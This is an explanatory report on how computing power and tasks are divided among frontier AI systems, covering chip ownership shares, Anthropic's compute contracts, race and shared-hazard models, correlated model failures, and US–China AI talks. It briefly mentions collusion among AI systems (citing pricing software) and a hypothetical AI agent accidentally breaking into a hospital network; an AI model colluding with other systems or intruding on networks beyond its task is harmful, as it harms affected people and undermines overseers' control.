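# Dividing computing power and work among frontier AI systems without an international agreement

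## What is being divided, and who divides it now?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the software that lets them act. A few companies build them. Each system needs a very large number of specialised chips, first to create it and then to run it for users, and chips are scarce enough that giving more to one system often leaves fewer for another. No international agreement covers how many chips each system gets or which system does which job. Companies mostly decide both through contracts and internal budgets, while governments influence these decisions with subsidies and export controls.

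The chips supply compute, the computing power that trains and runs an AI system. Engineers count it in chip-hours or in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on a chip. A model also needs data and algorithms, but those are easy to copy. Two companies can use the same algorithm at once, but not the same chip. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through compute largely because compute is physical: a large data centre is hard to hide, its owner can shut users out, inspectors can count the chips, and only a few firms can make them.

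Training builds a model by running data through it and adjusting it. Inference runs the finished model to answer questions and carry out tasks. The two put different demands on hardware, as Elon Musk's companies found at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, that they used for their Grok models. SpaceX, which bought Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, wanted to link Colossus 1 with two other sites more than ten miles away and train its most advanced models across all three. According to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX对外出租AI算力内幕曝光* (2026), a Chinese article that relies on Bloomberg's reporting, the network links were too slow, and Colossus 1 mixed several generations of chips. Machines in a training run have to stay synchronised, so the slowest ones delay the rest. SpaceX leased the whole site to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic wanted it mainly for inference, to loosen the usage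 limits on paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Because of limits like these, not every chip in a total count can be moved freely from one use to another.

Much of the growth in inference comes from AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. An agent uses more compute than a chatbot answering a question about a program, because it writes the program, tests it and fixes what fails, and every step needs additional compute.

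### Compute and work

Compute allocation is the division of compute among countries, companies, uses or AI systems. Work allocation is deciding which AI system or human gets which task. Fairly often, the way work is allocated does not follow from the way compute is allocated.

Cloud companies run some developers' models on their own machines for their own customers, as Microsoft does with models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may have no operational control over such machines, and so no way to move them to research, even though its model is doing the work on them.

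At Anthropic the gap may run the other way, because Claude could lose authority over some research decisions and still keep every chip it runs on. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But Anthropic has told investors that it is considering more human oversight of some research decisions as its models take on more of the research, according to Shetti and Basil's *La croissance du chiffre d'affaires d'Anthropic ralentit*.

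No established field covers the division of compute and work among frontier AI systems. Research on compute governance is about which countries and developers should have chips. The allocation policies that Sastry and colleagues list would favour beneficial kinds of AI, spread development across more countries, change the overall pace of development, or pool resources in one joint project. None of them addresses which of two finished systems should do a given task. Computer scientists who study groups of AI agents do examine how tasks are divided, but mostly within a single experiment or product. A full account has to draw on both bodies of research and on the documents that companies write for investors.

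### Among countries

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, November 2025), a memo on the website of Oxford's AI governance initiative. These are the most quoted national figures, and nobody appears to have published newer ones.

These percentages are uncertain because the memo's chart seems to cover less than a tenth of the world's AI chips. For October 2025, it shows 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together, or roughly 1.4 million in total. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and lets analysts add up chips of different makes.) Epoch AI's estimate of the world total, from January 2026, was above 15 million, according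 to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Three months of growth can't explain a tenfold gap. The memo's numbers are based on a dataset of AI supercomputers. The ranking is probably right, but the exact shares could be far off, especially if operators in one country disclose less about their machines than operators in another. Epoch AI's later ownership data can't be used to correct the shares, because *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) breaks the American side down by company but puts all Chinese customers into one category.

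National shares of computing power depend on where companies choose to build, whom chipmakers sell to, and how governments influence both, but nobody sets the shares directly. Governments pay for domestic data centres, subsidise access for researchers and smaller firms, and block chip sales to rivals.

Most countries would struggle to pay for computing power on this scale. Abecassis and colleagues count 24,000 AI chips in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, and Colossus 1 alone has more than nine times as many. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with over 100,000 chips each by 2027. The memo proposes that middle-sized economies pool their resources to share the cost of training. Training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards, so ten countries can split one bill. Inference costs rise with the number of users in each country, so there is little to gain from sharing them.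 The memo says such a partnership might start on rented machines, but warns that renting from foreign owners creates a dependence of its own.

### Among companies

Most frontier developers rent the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google is the largest owner, with around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of its share comes from chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

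Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the newest estimates of who uses the chips, covering research, training and inference at five developers in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% range | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent, Google |
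| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Its parent, SpaceX |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly two fifths of the 15 million in the world. That fits Epoch AI's view that most AI compute probably goes to other users, though the frontier developers' share is growing. Even the low estimate for OpenAI alone is larger than the Oxford memo's chart shows for the entire United States, which is another reason to read that chart as a sample. The table is also a year old, and the industry changes quickly. OpenAI's electrical capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts, and the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

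Chip owners commit computing power to users through long-term contracts. Anthropic's are the best documented because the company had to describe them before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in early November 2026 the company disclosed about $895.4 billion of future spending commitments, most of it for compute and infrastructure. A week later the figure was $900.9 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About half is due by the end of 2030 and the rest by 2045. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar commitment, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*.

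The amounts in the next table come from Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which also sets out the exit terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
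| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
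| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site |

Most of these are "take or pay" contracts. If Anthropic spends less than $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, it owes Amazon the difference, as Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains. This gives Anthropic a strong reason to use the machines and Amazon a strong reason to build them with Anthropic in mind. So contracts from 2026 will shape who has compute in the early 2030s, even if views about who should have it change by then.

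However, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, Infobae reports. Several suppliers still have to borrow the money for the chips, and Anthropic has warned investors that if lenders pull back, capacity could arrive late, cost more or never arrive, according to Shetti and Basil. Bond investors therefore also influence how computing power is divided. The dollar figures are also hard to convert into numbers of chips, because Anthropic doesn't disclose how many gigawatts it has bought or how its capacity splits among types of chip.

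The companies that rent computing power to AI developers also compete with them. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models, and their contracts with Anthropic total almost $400 billion. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that the incentives of Google, Amazon and Microsoft "may not be fully aligned" with its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic and resell Claude to their cloud customers.

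Rival developers thus rent from some of the same suppliers, though not necessarily in the same buildings. Amazon reserves its Rainier campus for Anthropic's models, and Anthropic has all of Colossus 1. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while training Grok at its newer sites. The choice of customer can be personal. According to CNA's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX data center deal*, Musk wrote that he leased Colossus 1 after a week in which he met Anthropic's leaders and "no one set off my evil detector", and that he would offer compute to other AI companies that make similar efforts to be good for humanity. He has since said that SpaceX might need to take the capacity back if compute became extremely scarce, 凤凰网科技 reports. From early 2027 either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. SpaceX will then be able to reclaim over 220,000 chips from a competitor within three months, which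 gives it a good deal of power over Anthropic even if it never does so.

Anthropic is trying to depend less on its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that the company plans to set up its own data centres. Outside partners would supply the land and power and run the centres day to day, and Anthropic would lease the computing capacity directly.

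### Among uses inside one company

An AI company has to split its chips between training new models, running research experiments, serving customers and doing its own office work. Outsiders know little about how this happens. Anthropic keeps all its compute in one pool shared by every kind of work, and its prospectus doesn't say how the company divides that pool, according to Tom's Hardware. The prospectus does say that customers want more compute than Anthropic can supply, so a chip used for research is one that a paying customer could have used.

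Companies' accounts partly show how they divide their compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Of that, $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and Claude's work inside the company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute more evenly, with roughly half going to research and training and half to inference. The comparison is loose because Anthropic's 66% includes the inference Claude does for Anthropic's own staff, and how to classify such uses is itself a problem.

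Formally, the company's managers decide. At Anthropic, they answer to an unusual set of owners. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the directors. Amazon has invested billions but has no vote and no board seat. Management runs the company day to day, which presumably includes dividing its chips.

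Companies that own their chips must also choose between their own AI developers and outside tenants. Google divides its fleet among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products, but discloses so little about the split that Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX seems to be favouring its tenants. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company now makes more than half its money from those two customers. Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine, and has warned engineers that they can be fired for wasting chips.

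### Among agents on one job

At the smallest scale, software does part of the dividing. In May 2026 Anthropic widely released a feature that lets an agent split a job among other, more specialised agents. CNA reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, told developers that the default had changed from prompting the tool oneself to "I will have Claude prompt Claude Code". A person still sets the goal, but the lead agent assigns the work. Because every helper runs on chips, assigning work also allocates a small amount of compute. Other software chooses the machines. According to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, Anthropic has built a layer that spreads its workloads over chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Task routing, which means deciding which model should get which request, is a further step with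 its own rules.

There is little public evidence at this level, and most of it comes from product announcements. Still, the agents clearly work under limits that people set elsewhere. When Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 lease, it doubled Claude Code's rate limits for paying customers and removed the peak-hour caps on two of its subscription plans. The amount of work a programmer could hand to agents that month therefore depended on a lease between two competing companies.

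## Why is dividing compute and work a problem for governance?

Companies divide many scarce resources, such as office space and cargo ships, by private contract, without calls for a treaty. There are four arguments that frontier AI is different. Competition may push every developer to favour capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, over safety. Developers may overuse a shared resource because nobody owns all of it. If one system does the same job everywhere, it could fail everywhere at once. And whoever assigns compute and work gains power over the people who need them.

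### The race between developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose either to restrain (move some compute from capabilities research to safety) or to race. The payoffs below are invented, and B faces the same table as A.

| A's choice | A's payoff if B restrains | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

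A penalty can change the result if someone can detect racing. Let p be the chance of detection and F the size of the penalty, so a racer loses pF on average. Racing then yields 4 − pF, against 3 for restraint, if the rival restrains, and 2 − pF, against 1 for restraint, if the rival races. Without the penalty, racing is better by 1 in both cases, so restraint becomes the better choice once pF is greater than 1. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is a lone racer's entire payoff. With a 5% chance it has to exceed 20, and a developer with less than 20 to lose has little reason to stop. Detection therefore probably matters more in practice than the size of the penalty, even though a large penalty can make up for weak detection in theory.

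Countries may face the same dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models each country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. In this model, a country that pauses for safety loses security while its rival continues, even if both would be safer going slowly.

People don't always respond to risk as the arithmetic implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe and move one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who faced 90% did not choose Unsafe significantly less often than players who faced 60%. The best predictor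 of an Unsafe choice was that the rival had just made one, and falling behind also seemed to matter. Frontier language models play more extreme strategies than people in a version of this game, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). The setback in the human experiment came from a random draw, not an inspector, and the analysis of rivals' moves was exploratory. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that raising fines alone would make a race safer.

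The bigger weakness of the two-by-two game is that it happens once and leaves out the danger both players share. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once either firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it's intermediate, racing and mutual restraint are both stable, and if it's high, restraint is stable but racing isn't. So whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous the technology is. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for longer builds a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

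The number of firms also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Each additional firm shifts more of the industry's total towards speed. Above a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. That would explain why executives who warn about AI also spend billions on it, and why some of them ask for regulation, since a rule that binds everyone removes the pressure to keep up.

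None of this measures how real developers treat safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates from one lab's 2026 accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. Anthropic's figures for the first half of the year give the same share. But that share includes both safety and capabilities research, which outsiders can't separate. OpenAI did give a number to check in 2023, when it pledged to spend 20% of the compute it had then secured on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. The race argument therefore has good theory and some laboratory evidence behind it, but there is almost no public data on how developers divide compute between safety and capabilities.

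### Danger as a shared resource

When a developer in the invented game switches from restraint to racing, it gains 1 and its rival loses 2. Economists often illustrate this kind of problem with a pasture open to every herder. An extra cow benefits only its owner, while all the herders share the damage to the grass, so they keep too many cows.

Chips are a poor fit for the tragedy of the commons, because every chip has an owner and a developer that wants more has to pay. Teams inside one company may share a pool of chips, but their managers can ration it. The risk of catastrophe fits much better, because a developer gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger.

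Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at one lab wipes out the value of all three. Slower capabilities research gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but it also delays the payoff. Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the accumulated risk before a lab accepted it. For N competing labs the answer is

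Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning the market, and π is the winner's prize as a share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan uses r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, which gives about 8.3% a month for three labs. If a single rule bound all the labs, they would accept the delay for 0.25%, because together they bear all the risk and none gains by arriving first.

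The term Nr represents the commons problem. Each lab bears a third of the risk it adds, so it demands three times the reduction, or 0.75%. Competition for the prize accounts for the other 7.5%. Gan also removes the commons problem and the competition separately.

| Situation in Gan's model | Compute spent on capabilities research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
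| Speed wins no prize, but each lab still counts a third of its risk | 0.33% | 12% |
| Speed wins the prize, but each lab counts all of its risk | 3.1% | 33% |
| One common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Competition for the prize supports only a little capabilities research on its own, and so does ignoring two thirds of the risk. Together they produce a race, because a lab that counts only a third of the risk gives every advantage of speed three times as much weight relative to that risk. Competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed.

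These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumes the racing labs' research share is 50%. The common rule's 0.06% would amount to stopping, but the model leaves out the money labs earn from customers along the way. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of catastrophe of 5 to 10%. When Gan lowers the 75% to 25%, competition explains only 44% of the difference and the commons problem explains most of it. A common rule still lowers the risk, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

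Gan's formula also counts only the labs' own losses, so it probably understates the problem in this respect. Many of the people AI could harm are not customers or shareholders of any lab, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

One careful lab might reduce the risk by setting an example, but it probably couldn't fix the problem alone. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when one firm credibly promises to go slower, its competitors slow down too. Gan finds a weaker effect. When one lab cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would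 achieve if it bound all three labs. In some variants of the model, a small cut makes rivals speed up.

The one other solution Gan finds is for every lab to publish its capabilities findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its research on the shared danger. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some work, and foreign competitors would read what they published.

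### The same failure everywhere

The third argument concerns work more than compute. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising it in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off, because they all make the same mistakes. If a single model screened every job application or checked every security patch, every organisation would have the same blind spots.

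Using several models is a remedy only if they fail at different times. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On a second set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the best systems may be less able to catch one another's mistakes.

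Programs written by AI show a similar pattern. In Ron, Baudry and Monperrus's *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote 48 working programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Programs written by people showed much the same pattern in the 1986 experiment that this one repeats. Having three programs vote still reduced average failures from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed.

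How often models make the same mistakes depends on which models are chosen. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how alike 38 models are by compressing their answers in pairs, since answers with shared patterns compress into a smaller file. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten other tests, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs scored 0.167 and the least similar 0.086. Buying from different vendors is a cruder way to avoid shared mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public data and test on the same benchmarks. It cites a study in which mixing models improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

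The size of the correlation depends heavily on how researchers measure it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs on 41 questions. Most of the labs failed together on 47% of the questions that at least one lab got wrong, but this fell to 14% when the same answers were scored differently.

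*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) presents the most serious challenge, and two of its authors had helped to build the case for worrying. Some questions are harder than others, so even unrelated models will tend to fail on the same ones. After the researchers allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. They don't conclude that the models are independent, because difficulty is measured by how many models fail a question. If all the models share a weakness, the questions that expose it will just look hard.

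Two models may fail on the same case because they share a flaw or because the case is hard for any model. Either way, neither can back up the other on that case, but the remedies differ. Choosing less similar models could help with shared flaws. It won't help much with cases that every model gets wrong, which need a person or a different method.

Uniformity can do harm, but it can also have benefits. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that use language models to choose applicants, with each employer interviewing the top quarter. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, almost everyone would get an interview. When the employers picked models at random, about 20% of applicants got none. If all of them used one model for the same job, 75% would get none. But when the simulation let employers fill vacancies and applicants choose among offers, hired applicants got jobs they liked better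 if all employers used the same model. Employers did best with the newest models, whose accuracy outweighed the disadvantage of their similarity.

Spreading work over many systems creates its own dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) surveys failures that arise between AI systems, in three categories that *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises as miscoordination, conflict and collusion. The survey's cases of collusion include pricing software in German petrol stations. A government that required ten different systems instead of one would reduce the risk of all of them failing together, but would add new ways for them to conflict or collude. Similarity may also intensify the race between firms, since *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that they are more likely to release products too early when their technologies are more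 alike.

### Power over who gets what

Sastry and colleagues define allocation as the ability to influence which AI systems get built, when, and by whom. That is a lot of power for anyone to hold, though how much a supplier has depends on its customers' alternatives. If SpaceX took back Colossus 1, Anthropic could probably get by on its other suppliers, but it would be expensive. A start-up with a single supplier would be much worse off.

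Whoever assigns the work also gains power, though this is easier to miss. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes sending each request to whichever of thousands of models suits it best. Software "judges" would rate the models and a "router" would pick among them. The lead authors work for Martian, a company that builds routers. The paper argues that this would weaken the few firms behind the largest general models, because small developers of specialised models can't reach users who put every question to one chatbot. That seems plausible, but some of the power would move from the models' developers to the router's operator, who would decide which models are eligible and what counts as a good answer. A developer whose model was never picked would have no customers, however good the model.

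Governments can also abuse the power to allocate compute. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of compute governance, since an agency that can deny chips to a reckless developer can also deny them to a critic or to a competitor of a favoured firm.

This conflicts with the first two arguments. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation can make people better off in some conditions. Someone worried mainly about races should want fewer developers, while someone worried about power, or about everyone depending on the same system, should want more. Gan's model doesn't include any harm the remaining labs might do with their position, so it can't show which concern should take priority.

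### The case for leaving it to markets

Quirke and colleagues borrow a 1945 argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek. Knowledge about what people need and what producers can do is scattered among millions of people, and no planner could collect it, but prices let them coordinate anyway. In the lease of Colossus 1, for example, SpaceX knew what its site was bad at and Anthropic knew what its customers were short of. An official with a national count of chips would have known neither.

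Similarly, work can be divided among systems without anyone assigning it. David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage, which Quirke and colleagues also cite, implies that even if one system is better at everything, total output is highest when each does what it is relatively best at. If the strongest model is expensive to run, customers have a reason to save it for hard problems and give routine ones to a cheaper model.

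A central allocator could also get things badly wrong, even by limiting compute. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, the effect of a limit depends on the number of firms. If there are few, extra resources make a catastrophe less likely, so a limit would increase the danger, but if there are many, a limit would reduce it. A regulator would have to know whether the industry is above or below the threshold, which depends on profits and risks that nobody can observe directly.

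Even a decision to spend more compute on safety leaves open where that compute should come from. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares taking it from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the baseline case, where half of a lab's compute goes to capabilities research, it should come from customers, as long as they can use the compute that becomes free when development ends. Once capabilities research takes more than about 64% of compute, it becomes the better source. The 73% in that one lab's accounts is above this threshold, but it combines several kinds of work. To settle the question, an allocator would need figures that companies keep private.

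Another problem is capture, where the allocator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention in frontier AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Large developers can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and they know more about the technology than any regulator does.

The main reply to Hayek is that prices reflect only the costs that somebody pays. Anthropic and its rivals pay for chips and electricity, but not for the danger they impose on everyone else. Hayek's argument is a good reason to let companies decide which chips run which job, but it doesn't show that they'll choose the right amount of risk. How much this matters depends on how large the risk is, and someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely can reasonably prefer to accept the market's mistakes rather than those a regulator would make.

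The market for compute also differs from Hayek's picture of many buyers and sellers responding to prices. It has few sellers, and a buyer locked into a long contract with one of them can't respond quickly to new information.

Governing allocation doesn't require assigning every chip. A common limit on one dangerous use, or a charge for the risk it creates, would leave companies free to trade the rest of their compute. This reduces the information problem, although someone still has to set the limit and check that companies follow it. To curb abuse of such powers, Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small-scale computing, reviewing the controls periodically, and using them only where waiting until after the harm would be too late. Those safeguards would protect small developers and universities better than they would protect a new challenger to the largest labs. The challenger would need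 enough compute to fall under the rules, and it would have had no part in writing them.

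## What have governments agreed, and what do they decide alone?

Governments have not agreed on a common limit for any dangerous use of compute. Existing AI agreements commit states to protecting rights, holding talks or, in one case, setting up a way to contact each other about accidents. Each government influences the division of compute through its own laws. The United States has the most influence, because American companies design most of the chips that frontier developers want and American export law applies to those chips abroad.

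| Arrangement | Who takes part | What states have to do | Does it divide compute or work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Signatories include the EU, the UK, the US, Canada and Japan | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, once they ratify | No |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Open to all UN members | Nothing binding | No |
| World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (2026) | 37 countries, including China, Russia and Brazil | Cooperate; no compute quotas are known | No |
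| Pax Silica (since December 2025) | 26 signatories, led by the US | Nothing binding | Only indirectly, through supply chains |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The US and China | Hold talks and set up the channel | No |

### Agreements among many states

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its convention is the only treaty in the table with detailed legal duties. States that join must assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge decisions that AI makes about them. These duties apply to public authorities and companies working on their behalf. Each state chooses how to deal with the risks from other companies.

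Most decisions about frontier compute fall outside the treaty. It doesn't cover national defence and mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems, so a company could double the size of a training run without affecting any state's obligations. The treaty is slightly more relevant to how work is divided, since a government that must let citizens challenge an AI system's decisions may think harder before handing those decisions over, but it doesn't address which system gets the work. China hasn't signed the treaty, and signing alone doesn't bind a state. The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it.

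The UN's work covers more countries but requires less of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and neither body deals with military AI. China and the US, the two countries with the most compute, disagree about where to negotiate. China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, while President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

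China launched its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 with 29 founding members, and it soon grew to 37, mostly developing countries, according to *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an opinion column in Hong Kong's The Standard. Its stated purpose is to stop Western technology companies from monopolising AI. It could eventually help poorer countries get compute, but the column mentions no promise to supply any, and Chinese developers are short of chips themselves.

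The American counterpart, Pax Silica, is a political declaration about securing the AI supply chain and reducing dependence on China. It bears more directly on how compute is divided, because its signatories include Japan, which makes chipmaking equipment, and South Korea, which dominates advanced memory. Such countries could strongly influence who gets chips without agreeing on a quota. The signatories are not a closed bloc, since Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and Singapore, another signatory, wants its systems to work with American and Chinese AI.

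### The United States and China

If the Oxford memo's rough national shares are right, the United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI compute, so a deal between only those two would cover most of it.

Officials from the two countries held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The White House fact sheet said that "the next exchange will occur by November 2026", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. (American documents now call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, because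 Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake.)

The November exchange seems to have been between the leaders themselves. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters they had agreed on "joint guardrails". He didn't say what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders wanted humans involved in major military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this.

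No separate session for officials or technical experts appears to have been announced. Before the summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. It is unclear whether they did. There is also no sign yet that the incident channel is running.

Suppose an American company's AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. For the channel to work, the company has to tell its own government, which has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, and someone in Beijing has to receive and understand the message. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system that makes large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would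 then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably hire technical staff to run the channel.

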